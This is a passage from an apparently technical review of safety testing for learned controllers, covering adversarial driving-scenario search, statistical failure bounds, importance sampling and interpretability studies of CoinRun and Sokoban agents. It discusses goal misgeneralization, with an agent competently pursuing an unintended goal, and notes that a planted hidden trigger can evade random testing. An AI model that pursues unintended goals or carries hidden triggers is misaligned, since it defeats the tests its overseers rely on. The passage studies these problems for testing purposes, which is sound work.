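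They responded by putting knowledge about driving into the reward. To account for blame, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that defines a minimum safe distance and the proper response when the distance becomes too small, which is mainly to brake hard enough. A collision now counted as a success for the search only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

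They tried this with one car and one pedestrian. Under the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

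To reduce repetition, the search gives a bonus to failures that differ from those already found. It measures the difference between two failures by dividing their trajectories into the same number of segments and averaging the distances between the centres of matching segments. With this bonus, a pedestrian caused 15 of the 25 failures in the two-car scenario, a lead car that braked too little caused 4, and the second car following too closely caused 6.

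The bonus helped, but pedestrians still caused most of the failures, because the bonus rewards new paths whether or not the car is at fault. Corso and colleagues left the combination of the two rewards for future work.

A probability model may also be unavailable. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a learned controller on a simulated motorway, where the search chose one of five manoeuvres for each of eight surrounding vehicles. That gives 390,625 combinations per step, and real drivers' choices depend on one another. Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label moments as dangerous or safe, trained a classifier on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching dangerous moments instead of favouring likely failures. In one of two set-ups, the median share of a run that broke the RSS rules rose from 21% to 32%.

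### Which crashes count?

Recent work often assigns blame for a crash by asking what a good driver would have done. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply this standard by replaying a crash with the other vehicle's movements unchanged while a model of such a driver controls the tested car's speed. The crash counts against the tested system only if the model driver avoids it.

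By this test, 88.7% of the crashes from their generator, CARS, were the system's fault, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three earlier generators. The CARS figure was 79.7% with a Japanese model driver and 97.1% with one based on RSS. All three models avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases. The models can only brake along the tested car's original path, so the test is unreliable for crashes that a driver would avoid by swerving. This may partly explain why the 88.7% figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts.

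The other driver's behaviour can also be the test. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, discard a crash if the other vehicle cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind. They write these conditions in signal temporal logic, so here the logic describes fair play by the opponent. With both vehicles able to brake at 5 m/s², the safe distance in metres is

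(follower's speed² − leader's speed²) / 10 + 0.2 × follower's speed + 5

The 0.2 is the follower's reaction time in seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the safe distance is 11 m, but it would be 35 m with a reaction time of one second. A crash after a cut-in at 20 m would therefore count against an automated driver that reacts in 0.2 seconds, but not against a driver who needs one second.

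Seyam's team instead checks whether the car had an escape route. They reject a scenario as unavoidable if no drivable path would clear the attacking vehicle by 4 m after a one-second delay, and this removed 15% of their attacks. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) use a rougher test in *Teach-to-Crash*. They call a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. By this measure, 39.8% of their crashes were avoidable when the car's target speed was 60 miles per hour and 80.3% when it was about 48. They describe the test as a heuristic and say they chose the thresholds themselves.

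An even simpler approach is to assign blame by fixed rules. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) blames the tested car for driving into a vehicle ahead, but not for being hit from behind. It always blames the car for contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, so it would include many of the crashes that Corso's team wanted to remove.

Using an existing driving program to judge whether an obstacle is passable is risky, because the program has faults of its own. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine partly in the lane and measured the remaining space. The car could fit past in every version, yet CARLA's rule-based expert driver hit the machine in every run. Treating those crashes as proof that the obstacle was impassable would have mislabelled every version.

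### Searching perception and control separately

Compositional falsification reduces the cost of searching through images by splitting the problem in two. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia introduced it in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), using an automatic emergency braking system whose network recognises vehicles in camera images. The method has four steps:

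1. Replace the network with a perfect detector and search for scenarios that violate the specification. Then do the same with a detector that is always wrong.
2. Keep the scenarios that are safe with the perfect detector but unsafe with the wrong one. Only in these does the outcome depend on perception.
3. Search for images from those scenarios that the real network gets wrong, varying a few features such as brightness and the position of the vehicle ahead.
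4. Put these errors back into the closed loop and check whether any of them causes a violation.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 m to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears 20 m ahead, the car will hit it even with perfect perception. If the obstacle appears at 60 m, the car has 35 m, or 1.75 seconds, before it must brake, and it will crash only if the detector misses the obstacle for longer than that. The image search can therefore ignore the first scenario and look for errors in the second that might last more than 1.75 seconds.

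Chakraborty and Bansal made a similar comparison in their taxiing study when they replaced the network's estimates with exact ones. The third step only has to run the network on single images, without simulating the whole drive, but an error in one image may disappear in the next. The method also needs a perception output that engineers can interpret and replace, which not every end-to-end model has.

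A search that starts from perception errors can miss failures in planning. Seyam and colleagues examined collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic closed-loop test. In 95.9% of them, the planner's own perception had detected the other vehicle, so a search for missed vehicles alone would have overlooked most of these collisions. A vehicle counted as detected if perception found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. With a threshold of 70%, the share was still 89.3%. Detection doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the other vehicle's speed or direction, so perception may have contributed to more crashes than these figures suggest.

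### Two searches against end-to-end models

In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) start from drives that ended safely. They tested InterFuser and TransFuser, two networks that combine camera and lidar data, on 120 CARLA routes, leaving out those on which the network already failed. Their method uses recorded positions and speeds to find near misses, such as a vehicle that would have crossed the car's path a moment later. It extracts ten seconds around each of up to four risky moments per drive and runs four variants of each, changing the model or steering of a nearby road user.

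For InterFuser, this meant 274 risky moments and about 1,100 short runs. The table gives the number of collisions found, averaged over three repetitions.

| How the method chose the moments | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| By how unfamiliar the camera images looked (SelfOracle) | 65 | 23 |
| By predicted near misses | 94 | 28 |

The gain was large for InterFuser and small for TransFuser. Naziri and colleagues also tested every second of the InterFuser drives to see how many collisions the near-miss method had missed. These exhaustive tests found 233 collisions, and the near-miss method found about 40% as many. The exhaustive tests took around 43 days of computing, while all 34,416 runs of the main comparison took about nine days.

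InterFuser's collisions occurred in all five types of traffic situation. For TransFuser, 17 of the 28 collisions came from situations in which another road user crosses in front of the car. The changes stay within the simulator's limits, but even a good driver might not have avoided some of the crashes, because a random turn of a nearby car's steering wheel can make a crash unavoidable.

Seyam's team pays more attention to the system under test and to variety. They avoided rendering video during the search by copying the planning part of each end-to-end model and feeding it exact positions through a small adapter network. This copy supplies gradients, which the search uses to find how the attacking vehicle should steer and accelerate to cause a collision.

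A single search of this kind tends to find the same failure repeatedly. The team therefore used MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. Their grid has five columns for the attacker's approach angle and five rows for the timing of contact. The search made up to 60 attempts per traffic scene and kept one attack from each scene, until it had 50 attacks for each planner. This took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus 70 to render the chosen scenes. They estimate that rendering inside the search loop would have taken 4,300 GPU-hours.

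SparseDrive collided with the attacker in 32 of 50 rendered scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. Six types of attack emerged without anyone specifying them. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking in front of the car.

The failures also helped repair the planners. Further training each planner on its own 50 scenes reduced SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP from 28.0% to 12.2% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Training DiffusionDrive on SparseDrive's scenes instead reduced its rate only to 30.8%, so the search had found weaknesses specific to each planner. The search did not find every weakness, since the stand-in for DiffusionDrive predicted only about half of the real planner's collisions on ordinary driving data.

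### Counting different failures

The number of distinct failures depends heavily on how researchers group them. Humeniuk's team found about 200 unique failures for each of two motorway controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator. They described each crash as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and grouped similar sequences. The grouping left about 12 patterns per controller, few enough for an engineer to study one by one.

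Ghazal's team reports about 404 "failure clusters" per search, but each search produced about 409 collisions, so nearly every collision formed its own cluster. Their method records the positions of two other vehicles at six moments, and their speeds in steps of 10 miles per hour. If one vehicle's target speed changes from 29 to 31 miles per hour, the crash counts as a new cluster. The cluster count shows that the search rarely repeated itself exactly, but it is weak evidence of how many separate weaknesses the search found.

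Bulat and colleagues measure where a system's behaviour changes instead of counting failures. In one test, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars step by step until no car could pass, and ran seven driving systems at each width. Some systems stopped at every blocked gap, while two, SimLingo and BridgeDrive, drove into the parked cars every time. CARLA's usual driving score multiplies progress along the route by a penalty for collisions and other violations. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo scored 52.2, while the systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. A search for low driving scores would therefore have favoured the runs in which the car correctly stopped.

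## What does a search that finds nothing show, and what does it cost?

When a search uses up its simulation budget without finding a counterexample, an engineer might draw one of three conclusions:

- The search found no violation.
- Violations are rare when inputs come from a stated probability distribution.
- No violation exists.

The record of the search is enough to support the first claim. The second needs statistics, and the third needs a proof, which for a learned controller usually involves analysing the network's weights. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that nearly all falsification methods support only the first claim. These methods are fast because they choose inputs cleverly, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the inputs they did not choose.

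A search can find no violation even when one exists. In the competition, 15,000 uniform random simulations found no violation of the speed requirement AT1, although several tools found one in every trial.

### What clean random runs show

Suppose that every run is an independent draw from the same distribution and fails with probability *p*. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

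(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 1,500 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.2%, or one failure in 500 runs. A system with that failure rate would still get through 1,500 runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) uses the general form of this bound. To show with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is at most ε, a tester needs at least ln β / ln(1 − ε) runs without a failure. For a limit of 0.2%, that is 1,497 runs at 95% confidence and 3,451 at 99.9%. Raising the confidence this much takes about 2.3 times as many runs, while a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

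The limit also depends on the formula. In their survey, Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit of about 3.5% for the same 1,500 clean runs. This limit is looser because the inequality holds for any number of failures, so it does not use the fact that there were none.

The limit applies only to the distribution of inputs that produced the runs. Real drivers don't set the throttle at random every five seconds, so a low failure rate under uniform random inputs is little evidence of a low failure rate on the road. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without any statistical evidence that the results apply to real traffic.

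The limit also doesn't apply to runs chosen by an optimiser. An optimiser uses earlier results to pick each new input, so its runs are not independent and don't follow the stated distribution. If it spends 1,400 of its 1,500 runs adjusting a single braking manoeuvre, a clean record is almost no evidence about other manoeuvres. Similarly, if 300 of the 1,500 runs fail, that doesn't mean the failure rate is 20%, because the optimiser was searching for failures. An engineer who wants both a search and a limit can set aside part of the budget for independent runs from the stated distribution. If 300 such runs are clean, the limit is 1%.

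Random testing can find no failures in a system where a directed search finds some, and both results can be valid. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports tests of a commercial self-driving truck system. Monte Carlo testing, which samples randomly from a probability model, found no failures. Adaptive stress testing found some, as did a method that trains a generative model to produce failures.

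### How many runs a rare failure takes

A search cannot try every input. The steam condenser in the falsification competition has one input, which stays constant within each of 20 segments. If each segment could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ possible signals. A computer that simulated a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. The chasing-cars system has two inputs of 20 segments each, which would give 10⁴⁰ signals.

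Random sampling avoids this problem, since the 3/*n* rule does not depend on the number of possible inputs. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failure is. A tester needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. At a minute per run, that takes 5.7 years on one machine, or about two days on a thousand machines. Estimating the failure rate to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, would take about 380 million runs, or some 730 machine-years. Someone who plants a hidden trigger can make it occur far less often than once in a million runs.

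The 3/*n* rule also applies to road testing. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) cites a US rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles. By that rule, a self-driving car would have to drive about 238 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. The tester draws inputs from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the realistic distribution *p*. Each failure counts not as 1 but as a weight, *p*(x)/*q*(x), which says how much more or less likely the input *x* is in reality:

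estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of *p*(x)/*q*(x) over the runs that failed

Suppose a lead car brakes hard in one of every 10,000 real encounters, and the tester makes it brake hard in half of the simulated ones. Each hard-braking run then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, all after hard braking, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 encounters. Plain sampling would need about 150,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

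A good proposal distribution is hard to find. The cross-entropy method builds one in rounds. It simulates a batch of inputs, shifts the distribution towards those that came closest to failure, and repeats until the batches contain failures. A related method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If 10% of runs bring a car within 20 m of its safety limit, 10% of those bring it within 15 m, and so on, six such steps give a probability of one in a million. Each step is common enough to measure with ordinary sampling.

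In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system, including its learned perception and control, on a simulated highway. Importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

Arief's team reports in more detail how many runs their method saves. In their driving experiment, one car cuts in ahead of the tested car while another follows close behind. A neural network learns from labelled runs which situations are dangerous. A solver then finds the most likely points in the dangerous regions, and the method concentrates its proposal distribution on them. The crash probability was about 2 in 100,000. Estimating it with a relative error of 20% took 431,210 runs with plain sampling, 2.4 times as many as the 178,832 their method needed. A more cautious version needed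 only 32,044 runs, but it gives an upper bound, which was more than five times the true value.

The method reduces the number of samples needed by more when failures are rarer. For a traffic-sign classifier that misread about two noisy images in a million, it needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. But preparing the proposal distribution took 72 hours, and the team stopped the solver after 100 points although many more remained.

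Stopping early matters because the weights correct the estimate only if the proposal distribution can produce every kind of failure. Suppose a controller has two unrelated faults, each causing one failure in a million runs, and the proposal covers only one of them. The estimate will settle at one in a million, half the true rate, and more runs will make it look more precise. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the problem on a mathematical example with three failure regions. An adaptive method can easily overlook the third region as it narrows its search, which biases its estimate.

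Statistical guarantees still depend on sampling the failures. The estimator in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) has an error bound for a finite number of runs, but it needs a proposal distribution that reaches the failures. Researchers can check directly for missed regions if they already know what the failures look like. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation to find the true variety of failures, then scores a failure generator partly on how much of that variety it reproduces. This check is practical only when failures are common enough to find at random.

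### Covering the input space

Without a probability model, a tester can instead measure how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible inputs. The simplest way to fill it is to test every point on a grid. This works when the input consists of two or three numbers, but not twenty. For each of the condenser's 20 segments, a tester would need five evenly spaced values to get within 10% of the range of every possible value. Testing every combination would take 5²⁰ runs, or about 95 trillion.

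Dispersion measures the largest gap between tests, as the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without containing a test. Because it is hard to compute in many dimensions, Corso and colleagues also describe an average version. It averages the distance from each point on a grid to the nearest test, with each distance capped at the grid spacing. Coverage is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the grid spacing.

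The result depends heavily on the grid spacing. Suppose the only input is a constant throttle and a tester has tried 0, 50 and 100. These three tests cover 100% of the points on a grid with a spacing of 50, 27% with a spacing of 10, and 14% with a spacing of 5.

Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. If a region makes up a quarter of the space but contains 70% of the tests, the difference for that region is 45 percentage points. Optimisers tend to score badly because they concentrate their tests.

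Testers can also measure coverage of the states the system reaches rather than its inputs. Many states may be unreachable, so full coverage may be impossible. One solution is to stop when further runs add little new coverage. Neuron coverage applies a similar idea to the units inside the network.

Driving scenarios often combine factors with a few options each, such as the weather, the road type and the behaviour of a pedestrian. Five factors with four options each give 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 scenarios contains every pair of options from different factors, and 64 scenarios are enough for every group of three. This is efficient if failures depend on only two or three factors. If a crash happens only when heavy rain, a bend, a parked van and a running child occur together, the 64 scenarios may miss it. An option such as "heavy rain" also covers many situations, and the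 controller may fail in only some of them.

None of these measures accounts for how close a test came to a violation. They can also count differences that don't affect what the controller should do. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that had no bearing on how the tested car should drive.

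### Part-X

Part-X, the algorithm that Pedrielli's team developed, tries to combine a search for violations with an estimate of how much of the input space violates the requirement. It starts with the whole space as one region and repeats four steps:

1. It simulates inputs spread across the region and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the kind that Bayesian optimisation uses to predict robustness values.
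2. It simulates more inputs where the model predicts that a low value is likely.
3. It uses the model to estimate the lowest and highest values in the region, allowing for uncertainty. If even the lowest is above zero, it labels the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, it labels the region as violating. Otherwise, it cuts the region into smaller ones and examines each separately.
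4. It spends some runs on regions that already have a label, and withdraws the label if the new results contradict it.

The algorithm stops when it has used its budget or when the undecided regions are too small to cut. It then estimates what share of the input space leads to violations. Pedrielli and colleagues prove bounds on the error, but the proofs assume that the robustness value changes smoothly within each region and that the model's settings are known. A tester with only black-box access can't fully confirm either assumption.

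A test of Part-X used a simulated F-16 fighter with a system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. This system follows fixed rules and is not a learned controller. The search chose the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. At each starting altitude, Part-X ran 50 times with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and random sampling had 250,000 simulations in total.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X repetitions with a violation | Random-sampling repetitions with a violation | Part-X's 95% interval for the violating share |
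|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.067% to 0.070% |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 to 0.0012% |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 to 0.0009% |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 to 0.000005% |

At 2,338.4 ft, none of the 250,000 random runs produced a violation, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate below 0.0012% with 95% confidence. Part-X still found violations there, the deepest about half an inch below ground level. Its interval includes zero at both 2,338 and 2,338.4 ft, despite the violations it found.

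The same mismatch is stronger in the 2026 competition, where only Part-X reported such intervals. The next table gives some of Part-X's results from trials with a budget of 2,000 simulations each.

| Requirement | Input format | Trials with a violation | 95% interval for the violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car speed) | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% |
| AT5_2 (stay in second gear for 2.5 s) | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
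| CCx (keep all five cars apart) | Free | 9 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| CCx (keep all five cars apart) | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| CC4 (gap between the last two cars) | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 |
| Steam condenser | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0.0027% |

The organisers' checker confirmed the counterexamples for AT5_2 and CCx. If they are right, the true share of violating inputs cannot be exactly zero for either requirement. Violations of AT5_2 are not especially rare, either. Random sampling found one in every trial, after 74 runs on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate the requirement. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the robustness values of gear requirements move in jumps, which a smooth model fits badly.

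Khandait and colleagues "refrain from an in-depth analysis" of these intervals, and the figures alone are not enough to identify what went wrong. They do show that such an interval describes a fitted model and can be wrong about the system. The CC4 result is the most worrying for a tester who uses only one tool, because Part-X found no violation and gave an interval of zero, while two other tools each found violations in eight of ten trials. A sensible precaution is to compare the interval with a batch of independent random runs.

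### What the simulations cost

The time a run takes varies widely between settings. The next table shows how long one machine would take to do 1,500 runs, the competition's limit, and three million runs, the number needed to see a one-in-a-million failure. The one-second and three-hour rows are illustrative. The CARLA figure is an average from the near-miss study by Naziri and colleagues, and the photorealistic one comes from Seyam's team.

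| Setting | Time per run | 1,500 runs | 3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small control model | 1 second | 25 minutes | 35 days |
| Short CARLA scenario | 23 seconds | 9.4 hours | 2.2 years |
| Six-camera photorealistic video, 5.4 seconds long | 1.4 hours | 88 days | 480 years |
| Large industrial model | 3 hours | 188 days | 1,030 years |

If a team can run a slow industrial model only 100 times, a directed search may still find a failure, but 100 random runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. With fast models, the search's own calculations can take longer than the simulations. On the competition's F-16 model, Part-X spent only 39% of its computing time on simulation.

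Surrogates such as ARIsTEO's formula reduce the number of runs on the real system needed to find failures, but not the number needed for a statistical bound. If the surrogate never fails, any bound calculated from its runs applies only to the surrogate, not to the real system.

Testers can also save runs by using earlier versions of the controller from training, which fail more often. Corso and colleagues describe a method that collects failures from these versions and trains a classifier to predict which conditions are dangerous. The tester then concentrates runs of the final controller on those conditions. The method relies on the final controller failing in similar ways to the earlier versions, so it is less useful for faults that appear late in training.

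A tester can also save compute by combining a rough simulator with an accurate one. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) use reinforcement learning to search for failures, starting in the rough simulator and moving to the accurate one after sampling enough of the situations the search meets. If the search then reaches unfamiliar situations, it can return to the rough simulator to explore them. Results from the accurate simulator also correct the rough one's predictions. At the end, the algorithm checks every failure against the accurate simulator and discards those that could not happen there.

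The demonstration used a four-by-four grid on which one agent tries to intercept another, and the low-fidelity simulator modeled the effect of puddles on movement incorrectly. The final check removes false failures, but it can't find real ones that the search missed because the low-fidelity simulator made them look impossible.

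## What does looking inside a controller reveal?

An engineer who repairs one failure without knowing its cause can't tell whether the repair will prevent the next one. Engineers use internal inspection to look for the cause inside the network. Most of the tools for this come from research on image classifiers and language models.

### Four tools on one small network

The cruise-control network described earlier has only five inputs and 100 units, which makes it a convenient example. The numbers below are invented.

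An attribution map scores each input by its influence on the output. When the input is a camera image, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. The simplest maps use gradients. Suppose the network brakes by 0.2 for every metre the car is short of the safe distance, up to a maximum of 3. When the car is 5 m short, the command is −1 and the gradient with respect to distance is 0.2. When it is 20 m short, the command is capped at −3, so moving the lead car by a metre does not change the command. The gradient is therefore zero, and the map shows distance as irrelevant, although distance is the only reason the car is braking.

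A more careful method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one:

score of an input = (actual value − reference value) × average gradient along the path

If the reference is a car exactly at the safe distance, the gradient is 0.2 for the first 15 m of the path and 0 for the last 5 m, an average of 0.15. The score is −20 × 0.15 = −3, which is the whole braking command. If the reference is a car 15 m short of the safe distance, the score is 0. The engineer has to choose the reference, and the map looks equally convincing either way.

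A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. A linear probe on one layer of the cruise network multiplies each of the 20 activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers could fit the weights so that the sum matches the lead car's speed in recorded runs, then test the probe on new runs. High accuracy would show that the layer contains the lead car's speed, but not that the network uses it. Here it would show very little, because the lead car's speed is the controlled car's speed plus the relative speed, and both are inputs to the network.

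Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Unit 7 might be active both when the lead car brakes and when the car exceeds its set speed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the layer's 20 activations as a longer list of features, say 80, of which only a few can be non-zero at once. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from those features. If this works, "lead car braking" and "above set speed" become separate features. A person or another program still has to work out what each feature means from the situations that activate it.

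In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe how the action changes. They can set the activation to zero (ablation), push it in a chosen direction (steering) or replace it with its value from another run (activation patching). Suppose the lead car is 42 m ahead in run A, where the network commands −2, and 80 m ahead in run B, where it commands 0.5. If copying unit 7's activation from B into A changes the command to −0.4, that unit accounts for 64% of the difference between the two commands (1.6 of 2.5). This shows that the unit affects braking in this situation. Whether it also affects the safety of the whole run depends on the closed loop.

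| Tool | What an engineer learns | Evidence of cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Which inputs the command responds to | Limited, and dependent on the method and reference |
| Probe | What information the activations contain | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which patterns recur in the activations | No |
| Intervention | Whether changing an activation changes the command | Yes, for that change in that situation |

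Patching requires one extra pass through the network for every place tested, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's difference between the two runs by the gradient of the output. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) checked this shortcut on two robot-control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*. Its estimates closely matched the results of actual patching for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but not for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. An engineer who uses the shortcut therefore needs to check a sample of its estimates by actual patching.

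Attribution maps have drawn the most criticism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some popular methods produce much the same map after the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones, so those maps can't explain what the network learned. Atrey and colleagues (2019) argued that maps are not enough to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents, and that researchers should change the game and see how the agent responds.

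### Two studies of CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, and in the standard version the coin is always at the right-hand end.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found features inside a trained agent that responded to obstacles, enemies and coins. They used attribution to follow failed runs step by step and traced failures to obstacles that the network had misread. They also edited the weights to blind the agent to particular hazards, then checked that those hazards made the edited agent fail, which gave causal evidence that they had identified the features correctly.

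Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a different fault without inspecting the network's internals. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles, because it had learned to go right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

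Feature-reading on ordinary levels would probably have missed the wrong goal, because going right and going for the coin lead to the same place. Finding a coin feature might even have reassured the researchers that the agent was looking for coins. They could have deleted the feature to see whether the agent still ran to the right, but only if they already suspected a problem. Moving the coin couldn't have shown why an agent misjudges an obstacle on an ordinary level, and someone had to think of moving it. A falsification search that varied only the obstacles and enemies would never have exposed the wrong goal, however many simulations it ran.

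Behavioural tests can sometimes suggest a mechanism. Langosco's team also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agents generally chose a yellow gem over a red line when tested, as if they had learned colour and not shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and tested them on more than ten million episodes. Many of these agents chose a green line over a yellow gem.

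The explanation is that the agent receives an image as separate grids of red, green and blue values. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents learn to rely on a particular channel and that the choice is arbitrary. Agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent didn't fit the pattern, because it preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape, and inspecting its network could have shown whether it had.

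The maze agents also raise a problem for inspection, because an explanation of one network may not apply after an engineer retrains it. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

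Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, have studied a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by trial and error. The network keeps an internal state from one move to the next, and it solves levels that require planning even though nobody programmed it to plan.

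In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the agent's future from its activations. They then changed the activations to alter a probe's prediction, and counted how often the agent's action changed accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Best-case effect on the agent's action |
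|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 13.2% |

The F1 score counts both missed cases and false alarms. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but changing what it read seldom changed what the agent did. Only the box-direction probe strongly affected the agent's behavior, and it could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The best-case figure counts a success if the agent could be redirected in at least one of three alternative directions without obviously trapping the box. Averaged over all directions, the box-direction probe's effect was 49.3%.

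A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one value per square of the board. Many channels correspond to a direction. A high value at some square in a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels and described how the plan forms:

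1. Some weights respond to boxes, targets and the player, and activate the channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps. An alternative path can then form.
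4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

To test this account, they repeatedly cleared what selected channels had stored from earlier steps and measured how much the share of solved levels fell. Clearing the 59 channels they had identified as holding the plan reduced the share by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels cleared does not fully explain the difference. They also rewrote the movement channels to make the agent take a different action, which it did 88.1% of the time. A simple automatic labelling method gave similar results on four more networks trained with different seeds, which partly answers the worry that an explanation may hold for only one training run.

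The two studies explain a few specific failures. The 2024 study found that, on levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the network pushed that box about four steps too early. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move prevented the mistake, and success over a larger set of levels rose by 4.7%. The agent often gains time by walking in circles, and its plan changes 60% faster while it circles. An observer who saw only the agent's moves might have recorded this as a fault.

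The 2025 account also suggested a repair. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and much larger boards need longer paths. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network sustained longer paths and solved a 40 × 40 level. This is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism, but one solved level is little evidence of how often the repair works. An engineer would still need to search for the levels on which the network fails.

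### When a robot reaches for the wrong object

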